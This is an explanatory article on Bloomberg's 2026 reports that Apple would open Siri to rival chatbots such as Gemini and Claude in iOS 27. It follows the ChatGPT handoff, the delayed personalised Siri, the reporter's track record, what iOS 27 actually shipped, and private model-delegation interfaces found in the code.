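# Apple's reported plan to open Siri to rival AI chatbots in iOS 27

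## What could Siri do with outside chatbots before March 2026?

Siri, Apple's assistant for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, answers or carries out spoken and typed requests. Since December 2024 it has also been able to pass some requests to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and show the reply. On 26 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to give other companies' chatbots, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, similar access in iOS 27, the next yearly version of the iPhone's operating system. When Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, ChatGPT was still the only outside chatbot available.

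### Assistants, language models and chatbots

For most of its history, Siri was a command-and-control system. Such software recognises a finite list of requests, such as asking about the weather or turning on the bedroom lights, and runs the matching code. For any other request, it can only say that it can't help. Brian Chen, Nico Grant and Karen Weise used the term in a March 2023 New York Times article to explain why Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant seemed so primitive next to ChatGPT. The article, quoted in MacStories' *The New York Times Declares that Voice Assistants Have Lost*, was based on accounts from former engineers and employees of the three companies.

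*Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), describes a classic way to build an assistant that performs tasks. Programmers write a frame for each task, with slots that accept certain values. GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977, was an early example. A frame for setting an alarm might have one slot for the time and another for the day. When the user says "wake me at seven tomorrow", the software fills both slots and sets the alarm. If nobody has written a frame for cheering up a sister, the software can't help with that. Siri's code may well differ from the textbook in its details, but it had the same basic limit, since somebody had to foresee each task.

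A large language model has no such list. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, until it can predict well which words come next, so it can continue almost any text, whether a question about tax or an unfinished poem. A chatbot is a product that lets a user converse with such a model. The user writes a message, the model produces a reply, and the earlier messages stay available so that the user can follow up. ChatGPT is a chatbot, and GPT-4o is the model that powered it when Apple announced the link with Siri. The distinction matters because another company can offer its chatbot to Apple's customers, or it can supply a model that Apple uses to build its own assistant.

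A command system handles only a few kinds of request, but it handles them in much the same way each time. A language model will attempt nearly any request, but its answer may be wrong even if it reads fluently, and it can't set an alarm unless someone connects it to the clock.

### What Apple had built around Siri

App Intents is Apple's way of connecting Siri to apps. Apple first let Siri work with other companies' apps in 2016, with iOS 10, through a framework that covered fixed kinds of tasks such as messaging, workouts and payments, according to a 2022 Apple developer session. App Intents, introduced in 2022, lets developers describe their own apps' actions and content. For example, Apple's *App Intents* documentation describes a music app that declares its songs and albums as things the system can refer to, and playing them as an action. Siri and other parts of the system can then find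 and use both.

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI features in its operating systems. Apple (2024) introduced it on 10 June 2024, with tools that rewrite, proofread and summarise text, an image generator named Image Playground, summaries of email and notifications, and a better Siri. At the time, it required an iPhone 15 Pro, or an iPad or Mac with an M1 chip or later. The first features reached users on 28 October 2024, when Apple (2024) released iOS 18.1, which did not yet include the ChatGPT link.

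Many of the models behind these features run on the device. Requests that need a larger model go to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that only the user, and not even Apple's staff, can see the data. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, an overview by Apple's engineers, the device encrypts each request so that only certified servers can read it, and the server deletes the data once it has replied. Apple committed to publishing the servers' software for outside researchers to inspect, and the device refuses to send data to a server that can't prove it is running a published version. (In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's cloud, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.) These protections did not apply to ChatGPT requests, which went to OpenAI under separate terms.

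### How the ChatGPT link worked

Apple announced Siri's link to ChatGPT in June 2024, on the same day as Apple Intelligence, and promised it for "later this year". It arrived on 11 December 2024, when Apple (2024) released iOS 18.2 and the matching versions for iPad and Mac. The Decoder, an AI news site, described this as later than planned because it had expected the link in the autumn, but Apple's wording allowed for a December release. People could use ChatGPT through the link for free and without an account, and ChatGPT subscribers could sign in to use their paid features.

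By March 2026, Siri could do more on its own than follow the old list of commands. In an example from Apple's support pages, a user asks for an alarm, corrects that to a ten-minute timer and then to fifteen minutes, and Siri sets the fifteen-minute timer. A user could also ask how the San Francisco Giants were doing, ask when "they" were playing next, and then have Siri add the game to the calendar. Siri could answer questions about Apple's own products, and it used ChatGPT for more open-ended questions.

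Apple's name for the link is the ChatGPT extension, in the singular. (Extensions, in the plural, is the name Bloomberg reported for the wider system planned for iOS 27.) It is off until the user turns it on. Suppose that a user has done so and asks Siri what to give an uncle who loves fishing for his 70th birthday, one of the sample requests that Apple suggests to Mac users. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, in its version of December 2025, sets out the sequence:

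1. Siri checks whether the user has explicitly asked for ChatGPT. Here the user hasn't.
2. Siri then checks whether ChatGPT might have useful results.
3. If so, Siri asks whether the user would like to use ChatGPT. The request has not yet gone to OpenAI.
4. If the user agrees, Siri sends the request to ChatGPT and presents the answer directly. The user never has to open the ChatGPT app.

The usual word for this is a handoff. (Apple also uses the name Handoff for a feature that moves a task from one device to another, which has nothing to do with chatbots.)

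Apple says Siri considers whether ChatGPT would help with a request. Accounts of the handoff often describe a slightly narrower test. MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri*, for instance, describes Siri as suggesting ChatGPT for a question that it cannot handle. That was probably the common case in practice, but Apple's samples include a plain request for a limerick about a tiger named Terry, with no mention of ChatGPT. Apple doesn't explain there how Siri makes the judgement, so users had no sure way of knowing beforehand which requests would prompt the offer.

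Users could turn off the question in step 3 through Settings, and Siri would then send suitable requests without asking. It still asked before sending photos or files, and OpenAI's *Apple Intelligence* help page confirms this for files.

The quicker way was to start a request for, say, a poem or ideas for a free afternoon with "Ask ChatGPT", which skipped both Siri's assessment and the request for permission. This also worked with whatever was open on the screen. A Mac user with a lease open as a PDF could have ChatGPT summarise it, after agreeing to send the file. With Siri AI, the rebuilt Siri that Apple released with iOS 27, users must now explicitly ask for ChatGPT before anything is sent to it, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*.

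Outside Siri, ChatGPT was available in Writing Tools, the menu for working on text that Apple Intelligence adds almost everywhere a user can type. Apple's own models rewrote, proofread and summarised existing text, while the Compose option used ChatGPT to write new text. Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac* gives the example of a bedtime story about a girl who befriends a caterpillar. The user describes the story, chooses how much of the existing document to include, and may be asked for details before or after the text appears. Compose could also use ChatGPT to illustrate the text, in a wider range of styles than the three Apple had announced for Image Playground.

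ChatGPT was also part of visual intelligence, an Apple Intelligence feature that let iPhone 16 owners point the camera at something and ask about it. In Apple's example, ChatGPT could explain a complicated diagram in a set of class notes. Google already had a small role in 2024 as a search engine, since the feature could send it an image to find out where to buy the item.

Apple described the ChatGPT extension as a help with answering questions and generating text and images. ChatGPT received the user's request, any attachments the user chose to send, and limited technical data. Apple had reserved searching the user's messages and taking actions in other apps for Siri.

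### The Siri that Apple promised and postponed

In June 2024, Apple announced the ChatGPT link alongside a larger set of changes to Siri. Siri would be able to use the user's personal information. Asked to play a podcast that Jamie had recommended, it would find the episode whether Jamie had mentioned it in a text or an email. It would also be able to use what was on the screen, so a user who received a friend's new address could tell Siri to add it to the friend's contact card. And it would take hundreds of new actions in and across apps, such as sending Saturday's barbecue photos to a named person.

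Apple also gave the example of asking Siri when Mom's flight would land. John Gruber, who writes the Apple-focused site Daring Fireball, used it to show how much Apple had taken on. Siri would have to search the user's email or messages for the flight, pick the current trip rather than one from 2019, and look up the flight's live status. Picking the right trip takes a kind of common sense that Siri had never had. Siri would also have to be right every time, because a wrong answer could mislead someone driving to the airport, while a line invented by a chatbot in a limerick does no such harm. Gruber called these features "the App Intents stuff" because they relied on Siri reaching into the user's apps, and he thought they were the most useful part of Apple Intelligence.

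When the ChatGPT link came out in December 2024, Apple still listed these abilities as due "in the months to come". On 7 March 2025 it postponed them. Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the 'More Personalized Siri' Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) printed the statement from Apple's spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy. In it, Apple counted the ChatGPT link among its improvements to Siri over the previous six months. Apple said that the personalised Siri needed more time than it had expected, and that it now planned to release the features "in the coming year".

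Gruber took that phrase to mean that Apple was moving the features to its next annual cycle of operating systems, which would begin in autumn 2025. The features didn't arrive then, and on 26 March 2026, more than a year after the statement, MacRumors was still describing the overhaul of Siri as something Apple planned to do.

Apple rarely announces a delay. This one was awkward because, as Pixel Envy's *Apple Confirms Delayed Launch of Personalized Siri Features* pointed out, the company had already promoted the features in celebrity advertisements for its flagship iPhones. A week later, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) summarised Gruber's distinction between the Apple Intelligence features that Apple had demonstrated to journalists, all of which had shipped, and the personalised Siri, which Apple had shown publicly only in a concept video.

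Apple's statement of 7 March gave no reason for the delay. Writing the same day, Gruber blamed the schedule. He believed Apple would have held back Apple Intelligence until 2025 if not for the excitement over generative AI in the industry and on Wall Street. He also noted that language models don't behave the same way every time, which makes a schedule that depends on them hard to keep. Willison had a hunch that security was involved. His guess is reasonable, because software that reads a user's mail and can act on the user's behalf is an attractive target for anyone who can email that user.

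Apple had been well placed to offer Siri features that might have set it apart from chatbots, but because of the delay, customers still did not have them in 2025. Gruber thought that only Google, which also runs a mobile platform, was in a comparable position to offer them. In 2023 the New York Times had judged that Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant had all lost out to chatbots. Two years later, Siri still depended on another company's product for many open-ended questions. An iPhone owner who wanted a capable general assistant could use ChatGPT through Siri or open another company's app. By March 2026, according to MacRumors, Apple was planning a chatbot version of Siri based on Google's Gemini models.

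## What exactly did Bloomberg report, and on what authority?

Bloomberg reported the plan in two articles by Mark Gurman, who covers Apple. The first, on 26 March 2026, covered Siri. The second, on 5 May, reported that the plan also included tools for writing and images. Both relied on unnamed sources, and Apple declined to comment on either.

### The March report

Bloomberg's own site carries the opening paragraphs, as Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026), and a Malaysian newspaper reprinted the full text, as The Star's *Apple plans to open up Siri to rival AI assistants* (2026). Bloomberg made five main claims:

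1. Chatbot apps that a user had installed from the App Store would be able to answer requests made through Siri. Someone with the Gemini or Claude app could send it a question from within Siri, as people could already do with ChatGPT. The chatbots would also work with a separate Siri app that Apple was preparing, and with other Apple Intelligence features.
2. Users would turn each service on or off in the part of Settings that covers Apple Intelligence and Siri. Apple called the system Extensions. The same menu would lead to a new section of the App Store, where users could find more services.
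3. The change would cover the iPad and the Mac as well as the iPhone.
4. ChatGPT would no longer be the only outside chatbot in Apple's software. Bloomberg did not report that Apple would remove it.
5. Apple would announce its new operating systems on 8 June, at its yearly Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC). The opening of Siri was part of a wider overhaul of the assistant planned for iOS 27. Bloomberg warned that the features "could still change before then or get delayed".

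Users would say which service should handle each request. Chatbot companies would add support to their own apps, so Apple would no longer have to negotiate a separate deal with each one, as it had with OpenAI. According to Bloomberg, the idea dates from the development of Apple Intelligence, when Apple imagined Siri connecting to several AI services, including specialised ones such as a chatbot for doctors.

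Google has two separate roles in the story. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would underlie the next generation of Apple's own models, including those behind Siri. Gurman wrote that Extensions was separate from this arrangement. Extensions would let users reach the Gemini chatbot itself, if Google adapted its app.

Bloomberg used only Gemini and Claude as examples of how the system would work. It also listed Perplexity, Amazon's Alexa, Meta AI, xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Copilot, but only as AI apps already on Apple's platforms. It said it was unclear whether Apple would admit any AI app or require some kind of approval. The article quoted nobody from Google or Anthropic and did not report that either company had agreed to take part.

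### The May report

Six weeks later, Bloomberg reported that users would also be able to choose outside models for generating and editing text and images. Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) has the opening of the article, and The Star's *Apple to let users choose rival AI models across its iOS 27* (2026) has the full text. The article named Writing Tools and Image Playground and gave autumn as the release date for all three operating systems.

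This was not entirely new, since the March article had already mentioned "other features" of Apple Intelligence without naming them. The May article added that Apple had been testing integrations internally with at least Google and Anthropic, which the March article had mentioned only as examples. An internal test doesn't commit the other company to releasing anything. The May article also reported that Apple would keep offering its own models and planned to tell users that it wasn't responsible for what outside models produced.

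Users would also be able to pick different voices for different models. Siri might answer a question about the user's calendar in one voice, and Claude a question about Roman history in another. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) explained that this would let the listener tell which model was answering.

Bloomberg's March and May reports each quoted a message from test versions of the software, but the wording differed. The March message said that Extensions let "agents from installed apps" work with Siri and other features, while the May message referred to "generative AI capabilities from installed apps on demand". Apple may have rewritten the message, or there may have been two. Bloomberg wrote only about sending queries to chatbots and, in May, about making text and images. It did not report that Claude, for example, would be able to move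 a meeting through Siri. The March wording could suggest this because people in the industry often use "agent" for software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

### What Bloomberg left open

The two articles differ slightly on how users would choose a service. Users would specify one for each request, according to the March article, or select services in Settings to power Apple Intelligence features, according to the May article. Both could be true if, for example, Settings determined which services were available and the user then picked one by name. Or Siri might use one method and Writing Tools the other.

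Bloomberg did not say whether Siri would suggest Claude or Gemini unprompted, as Siri did with ChatGPT, or how Siri would choose between them if a user had turned on both. It also did not say whether ChatGPT would keep its built-in place or become another app people had to install. It gave no details on what data an outside chatbot would receive, whether people would need an account with the chatbot's maker, or which countries would get the feature.

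The timing was also uncertain. *Beyond ChatGPT*, a Tom's Guide article on the March report, noted that Apple had released its AI features in stages since 2024. Extensions might therefore miss the first version of iOS 27 and arrive in an update as late as spring 2027.

### The sources

In March, Bloomberg attributed the plan to "people with knowledge of the matter", who did not want to be named because Apple had not announced it. In May, the reason given for anonymity was that the plans were private. Bloomberg did not say how many sources it had or whether they worked at Apple. Thurrott's *Apple Will Reportedly Allow Third-Party Models to Power Apple Intelligence Features* says the May report had two sources, but the text in The Star gives no number.

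The messages from the test software suggest that someone at Apple had written text for a settings screen. This is different evidence from a source's account, which can misremember a meeting or describe a plan that has since changed. But Bloomberg did not say how it obtained the messages, which may have come from the same people, and companies do test features that they never release.

Apple's refusal to comment tells us very little. The company gave Bloomberg neither a confirmation nor a denial.

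Other outlets soon carried the story but added no independent confirmation. Reuters' *Apple plans to open Siri to rival AI services, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) attributed everything to Bloomberg and noted that Apple had not immediately responded. Arab News did the same with the May report. Other coverage that spring most likely relied on Gurman's reporting too.

### Gurman's record

The reports' credibility therefore depends a good deal on Gurman. He was still in high school when he made eight predictions about Apple's 2012 developer conference. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *WWDC*, a rumour checklist for Fortune, counted seven as correct. The eighth was for MacBook Airs and iMacs with high-resolution Retina displays, which Apple had still not released two years later.

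A few enthusiasts' websites have tried to measure Gurman's accuracy. In March 2022 AppleTrack rated him at 86.4%, just behind the 86.7% it gave its own rumours. A year later, somebody replied to raythompsontn (2023) with a screenshot of a similar site, Apple Scoop, which rated him at 84.38%. The exchange was in *Wrong More Than Correct*, a MacRumors forum thread whose title describes Gurman. Someone asked in another post whose metric it was.

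These sites decide for themselves what counts as a prediction and whether it came true, and the samples can be small. Apple Scoop bases its score for *9to5Mac* on 26 rumours. A single percentage also combines claims of very different importance. In AppleTrack's *AirPods Max leaderboard update* (2020), Gurman's score fell slightly after Apple released the headphones, which he had reported on two years earlier. He had got the basic design right but was wrong about launch dates and a leather version. All these scores are several years old, and none is specific to Siri.

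It is more useful to check what he had reported about Siri and Apple Intelligence:

- On 28 July 2024 Gurman (2024), in *Apple's new AI features won't be ready for the initial launch*, reported that Apple Intelligence would miss the first release of iOS 18. He was right. The first features came with iOS 18.1 in October.
- Around the start of that month, he had reported that Apple planned to make a deal with Google official in the autumn, which would bring the Gemini chatbot to Apple Intelligence alongside ChatGPT. Android Authority's *Google's Gemini could be in Apple Intelligence by this fall* (2024) and 9to5Mac's *Apple rumored to announce integration with Google's Gemini chatbot this fall* both passed this on. No such announcement had come by December, when 9to5Mac quoted him as still expecting Gemini, but later. Bloomberg wrote in March 2026 that the effort had "never materialised".
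- In January 2026 he reported that Apple would unveil a new Siri in February, in a test version of iOS 26.4, and a fuller overhaul in June for release in September with iOS 27. Thurrott's *Gurman Details Schedule for Siri's Transformation* and AppleInsider have the details. The February unveiling didn't happen. The June and September dates were correct.

Three reports are too few for a success rate, but in the ones that missed, Gurman seems to have known what Apple was working on and been wrong about when, or whether, it would appear. The Gemini report is the closest precedent for Extensions, because it too would have put a second chatbot into Siri. Apple itself had said in 2024 that it was working on this, so Gurman was probably right about the plan, and Apple didn't carry it out. In March 2026, then, there was good reason to believe that Apple was building Extensions, but less reason to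 expect it by September.

### Errors in the retelling

Many outlets summarised the March report accurately, but some made mistakes that matter. PYMNTS, a business news site, ran its story under the headline *Apple Says It Will Let Siri Access Multiple AI Assistants*, though Apple had not said this. The article itself credited Bloomberg's unnamed sources and added that Apple had not immediately replied to a request for comment.

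TechRepublic's *iPhone's Next Upgrade* (2026) said in its headline that Siri "Could Soon Run on Gemini, Claude, and More". That confuses Extensions with the models behind Siri itself, two things Gurman had kept separate.

The coverage changed Bloomberg's list of companies mainly by making uncertain candidates seem more certain. Bloomberg had said that it didn't know whether apps such as Grok and Copilot would be allowed in. iClarified's *Apple to Open Siri to Third-Party AI Assistants Like Gemini, Claude* (2026) changed this to uncertainty about "how quickly" Apple would support them, which implied that they would be admitted. Tom's Guide wrote that "any" chatbot from the App Store could connect to Siri, though it mentioned the question of approval further down. Two readers had already picked Grok in the comments on the MacRumors article about the March report.

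Extensions would have required people to install a separate app for each chatbot. Bloomberg wrote of "chatbot apps installed via the App Store", and the settings menu would send users there to get more. Some have assumed no separate app would be needed, perhaps because people could use ChatGPT through Siri without opening its app.

In its article on the May report, MacRumors wrote that users could set an outside service as the "default" for features such as Writing Tools, although Gurman had not used that word. A default normally applies until the user changes it, but the message in Apple's test software described outside models as available "on demand".

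The last error affected how people judged the report afterwards. MacRumors had written in March that Apple planned to announce the third-party option at its conference on 8 June, but left out Bloomberg's warning about changes and delays. Apple showed the new Siri that day but not Extensions, and Tom's Guide's *7 things the leaks got wrong about Apple's WWDC 2026 keynote* included Extensions. Gurman's article had made a June announcement seem likely, but his main claim was that Apple was building the system, which the keynote couldn't disprove. In September, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) supported that claim, reporting that someone had found private code in iOS 27 that allowed Claude to appear in Siri in the same way as ChatGPT.

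## What has Apple announced and released since?

Apple has released a rebuilt Siri since the March report, but it hasn't announced the feature Bloomberg described, which would let users choose among chatbots. As of 7 December 2026, ChatGPT was still the only outside chatbot available through Siri, and users had to ask for it.

### The June announcement

At its developer conference on 8 June, Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI, much of which it had promised two years earlier and then postponed. Siri AI can search a user's messages, emails and photos, for instance to find a restaurant a friend recommended in a text. It can also work with what is on the screen. If a text mentions a potluck, the user can discuss with Siri what to bring and then add a recipe to the Notes app.

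Other parts went beyond the 2024 plans. Siri AI looks up answers on the web, such as when and where to see the next solar eclipse, and the user can ask follow-up questions as in a chatbot. It also has its own app, which saves conversations and syncs them between devices, so a user can start one on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone. Bloomberg had reported in March that Apple was preparing such an app.

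All this left less for ChatGPT to do. In 2024 Apple had relied on ChatGPT to answer open-ended questions, write new text in Writing Tools and explain what the camera was pointing at. In June 2026 Apple showed Siri doing all three. Siri can write a first draft from a description, and in Mail and Messages it can imitate how the user usually writes to a particular person. The iPhone's Camera app has a Siri mode that can, for example, give nutritional information about a plate of food.

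Apple didn't mention ChatGPT, Extensions or any other company's chatbot in that press release or in its overview of the new software, *WWDC26* (2026). Apple's newsroom index of June announcements (2026) has eight items from around the keynote, none with a headline about outside chatbots. According to The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri*, Extensions was also missing from the slides and demonstrations. Two days later, Pritchard (2026) wrote in Tom's Guide's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* that iOS 27 still lacked this "very important feature".

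Apple came closest to addressing the subject in a statement about Europe, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). Apple wrote that it had proposed ways to bring Siri AI to the EU "while safely supporting other virtual assistants", and that regulators had accepted none of them. Apple announced no new feature in the statement.

Apple did not confirm its first Extensions partners that day, although some web pages say it did. The mistake probably comes from Apple's developer guide *What's new in iOS 27*, which names Claude and Gemini in a passage about the Foundation Models framework, Apple's tools for developers who want to use language models in their own apps. These developers can now choose Apple's models, "cloud models like Claude and Gemini", or those of another provider that follows Apple's technical rules. For example, a recipe app could use Claude to suggest a substitute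 for buttermilk within the app, without involving Siri.

Google supplies models to Apple, which may have added to the confusion. According to The Next Web, Siri AI runs on a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.

At the conference, Apple also did not confirm the May report about outside models for writing and images. It announced new versions of Writing Tools and Image Playground, but no choice of models for either. iGeeksBlog's *Here are all the new Apple Intelligence features in iOS 27* says, fairly, that third-party AI "still sits around the edges".

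### The switched-off settings panel

Less than a week after the keynote, Gurman reported that Apple had built the system anyway. iClarified's *Apple Has Built a Framework for Third-Party AI Models in Siri [Report]* (2026), published on 14 June, reports that an internal framework in iOS 27 lets users choose between Siri, ChatGPT, Gemini and other outside models. The Next Web adds that Apple had built a settings panel and a dedicated section of the App Store, but had switched them off from its own servers. Apple had also discussed access with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

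The companies had specifically discussed entitlements, which are permissions that Apple grants to particular apps to use restricted parts of the system. In March, Bloomberg didn't know whether Apple would admit any AI app or require approval. If chatbots need an entitlement, Apple will decide which ones to admit.

OpenAI took part in the talks even though ChatGPT was already in Siri, which may mean that Apple intended to move ChatGPT to the new system alongside the other chatbots. Gurman reported that the three companies had held discussions, but not that any of them had reached an agreement.

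Apple could probably use the switch on its servers to turn on the panel without releasing a new version of iOS, so the panel's absence from a later update means only that Apple hasn't turned it on yet. The chatbot companies would also have to adapt their apps, and Apple would have to grant the entitlements.

The Next Web relies on Gurman for the settings panel and the App Store section, though its opening description of support for Extensions in the test version of iOS 27 might suggest that its reporters had found that support themselves. In September, a developer known as pdfu found private interfaces for outside models in the finished software. *Siri-Unterbau* (Nicolas, 2026), an article for the German site ifun, noted that they weren't open to the public. The discovery makes it very likely that Apple had done much of the underlying work, but the evidence for the settings panel and the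 App Store section still comes only from Gurman's report.

Apple itself had neither confirmed nor denied in June that Extensions would come with iOS 27, according to The Next Web.

### iOS 27 and the people who can use it

MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026) reported that developers could test iOS 27 from 8 June and that Apple promised a public beta for July. Testers had to join a waiting list for Siri AI. At its 9 September launch of the iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone Duo, Apple said it would release iOS 27 the following Monday.

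iOS 27 duly came out on 14 September, with what AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026) called the "long-awaited overhaul of Siri". For the postponed features, the wait had lasted more than two years. Apple still labelled Siri AI a beta, as iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness* (2026) pointed out, meaning that customers were using something the company regarded as unfinished.

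Not everyone who can install iOS 27 gets Siri AI, and not everyone with Siri AI gets all of it:

- iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later models, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Siri AI Is Finally Here With iOS 27*.
- Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro, a 15 Pro Max, or an iPhone 16 or later. Apple's release notes, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 27* reprints, give this list. Siri AI also works on iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, the iPad mini with an A17 Pro chip, the MacBook Neo, the Vision Pro headset and recent Apple Watches.
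- The most expressive voices and the improved dictation need still newer hardware, because they depend on the most powerful model that Apple runs on the device itself. In June Apple listed the iPhone Air and iPhone 17 Pro, and iPads with an M4 chip or Macs with an M3 chip or later, provided they have at least 12 GB of memory.

An iPhone 14 therefore runs iOS 27 but not Siri AI. Its owner hasn't lost ChatGPT in Siri, because that integration was part of Apple Intelligence and never worked on the phone.

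At first, Siri AI supported only English. Apple planned to add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October, though iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026) noted that Canadian French would not be available at launch.

Apple also left out two large markets. In China, none of the new Apple Intelligence features are available while the company deals with regulatory requirements. In the EU, Apple withheld Siri AI from the iPhone and iPad, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a law that obliges large platforms to open certain functions to competitors. It did offer Siri AI there on the Mac and the Vision Pro. Someone in Dublin with a Mac and an iPhone can thus use the new Siri on the Mac only. (The Next Web wrote that Siri AI would not launch in the EU at all, which is too broad.)

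Apple's documents conflict on whether the Apple Watch will have Siri AI in the EU. The press release on Siri AI includes the watch among the supported devices, while *WWDC26* lists it as excluded. The exclusion is more likely to be right, since Apple promises Siri AI only for the Mac and the Vision Pro in its separate statement on the EU.

The next update for most people was iOS 27.2, on 26 October. *iOS 27.2 now available* (Miller, 2026) explained that iOS 27.1 was only for the iPhone Duo, which had gone on sale the week before. The new update brought Siri AI to more people, and on the same day Apple (2026) announced that Siri AI was available in more languages, presumably the five it had promised for October. *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates* (Washenko, 2026) reported updates for all of Apple's platforms. Apple had now passed up three obvious chances to introduce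 Extensions: the keynote, the September release and this update.

### ChatGPT in the new Siri

There are two ways to use ChatGPT through Siri in iOS 27.

In June, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) described the test version of the new Siri app. The app starts with Siri. To use ChatGPT, a user presses and holds the text field, taps "Ask…", and picks ChatGPT from a small menu. Siri and ChatGPT were the only two options, though Mendes thought Apple could add other chatbots there.

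The other way is to name ChatGPT in the request. If a user asks what to give an uncle who loves fishing, Siri AI answers the question itself unless the user asks for ChatGPT's ideas.

MacRumors' *Switch Siri AI for ChatGPT on Your Mac* (2026) reported on 29 September that in macOS 27 Siri no longer suggests ChatGPT, which answers only when the user asks for it. No setting makes ChatGPT the default assistant.

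That article is about the Mac, but the rule in Apple's *iPhone User Guide* appears to be the same. iPhone owners who have iOS 27 without Siri AI, such as those in the EU, presumably keep the older Siri and its suggestions.

ChatGPT remained the only outside chatbot but became easier to miss. iPhone owners who had turned on the ChatGPT integration used to come across it when they asked Siri something difficult, but now they have to remember that it exists. The change also removed some of the uncertainty about which requests Siri would pass on, because the user now decides.

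People can still open the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini app and type a question there, but they can't reach Claude or Gemini by asking Siri.

### iOS 27.3 and the latest reports

Apple began testing iOS 27.3 in early November. Hardy (2026), in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta*, reported that developers could begin connecting their apps to Siri AI, which uses them to carry out tasks. This differs from Extensions, which would let another company's chatbot answer in Siri's place. Customers will have to wait until at least the spring, when Apple will start accepting apps that use the new connections, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*.

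Siri AI should also gain more control over Apple's own apps in spring 2027, according to the title of AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026). Neither plan includes a choice of chatbots.

The main features of iOS 27.3 don't include one either. Espósito (2026), in *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027*, highlighted a redesigned Health app, two Apple Watch features named Live Rewind and Siri Recap, and improvements to Siri AI. mobiFlip's *Apple iOS 27.3* (1 December 2026) mentions new languages for Siri AI, though not German, and still has no details about the EU.

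The update was nearly finished by then. MacDailyNews' *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026) reported that Apple sent developers the third test version on 30 November. According to MacRumors' *Apple Seeds iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 Release Candidates* (2026), Apple followed on 7 December with a release candidate, the version that goes to the public if nobody finds further bugs.

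Between mid-October and 18 November, Apple (2026) published news about new Macs, podcasts and its financial results, among other things, but none of the headlines mentioned Extensions or other companies' chatbots in Siri.

On 6 December, Levytam (2026), in *Apple Considers an App Store for AI Agents [Gurman]*, summarised Gurman's claim that Apple had discussed a store for AI agents. Downloading an iPhone app could automatically install its companion agent. This resembles the App Store section in the March report and the message in Apple's test software that mentioned "agents from installed apps". The agent store could be a later form of the same plan or a separate one. Gurman said Apple had discussed the store, which is an earlier stage than the panel he said it had already built.

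### The March claims so far

The table compares the main claims in Bloomberg's March report with the position on 7 December 2026.

| Claim in March | Can people use it? | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Apple will overhaul Siri in iOS 27 and announce it on 8 June | Yes, as a beta, on supported devices and outside the excluded regions | Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June and released it on 14 September |
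| Siri will have its own app | Yes, with Siri AI | Apple announced the app on 8 June |
| Chatbot apps from the App Store, such as Gemini or Claude, will answer requests made through Siri | No | MacRumors reported private code that would let Claude appear in Siri; Apple has announced nothing |
| These chatbots will also work in the Siri app | Only ChatGPT, which was already in Siri | Mendes found two choices in June, Siri and ChatGPT |
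| They will work with other Apple Intelligence features | No | Apple updated Writing Tools and Image Playground without announcing a choice of outside models |
| Users will turn each service on or off in Settings and find more in an App Store section | No | Gurman reported in June that Apple had built both and switched them off, according to The Next Web |
| The system will cover the iPad and Mac as well as the iPhone | No | The private interfaces are in macOS 27 as well as iOS 27, according to Nicolas |
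| Chatbot companies will add support to their own apps, without a separate deal for each | No | Apple discussed entitlements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web; the terms are unknown |
| ChatGPT will no longer be the only outside chatbot | No, it still is | Siri AI users must now ask for ChatGPT explicitly |

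## How would another company's chatbot work inside Siri?

The day before iOS 27 came out, pdfu posted two videos of outside models working in Siri in ways that aren't available to customers. Both used private interfaces in Apple's software. In one, Siri hands a request to Claude, much as it can to ChatGPT. In the other, an OpenAI model replaces the model that runs Siri AI on Apple's servers.

People often confuse these interfaces with two that Apple has made public, but neither of those adds Claude to Siri's menu of chatbots. One lets developers use Claude inside their own apps. The other, which developers have been able to test since November, lets Siri AI carry out tasks in those apps.

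### Model Delegation: Siri passes a request to Claude

Model Delegation is a private interface in App Intents, the framework developers use to make their apps' features available to Siri. Apple's own software can use Model Delegation, but Apple hasn't opened it to other developers.

Kolacz (2026), in *Czy Siri AI można całkowicie zastąpić przez Claude'a lub ChatGPT?*, describes the Claude video in detail. A Mac user opens the "Search or Ask" bar and picks Claude from the "Ask…" menu, which on anyone else's Mac offers only ChatGPT. With the Claude extension turned on, the user then sets a reminder:

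1. The user tells Siri to ask Claude to create a reminder.
2. Siri passes the request to Claude.
3. Claude interprets the request and returns the task to Siri.
4. Siri creates the reminder in Apple's Reminders app.

The last two steps are new because here Siri acted on what Claude returned. When Siri sends a request to ChatGPT, it only shows the user the answer or image it gets back.

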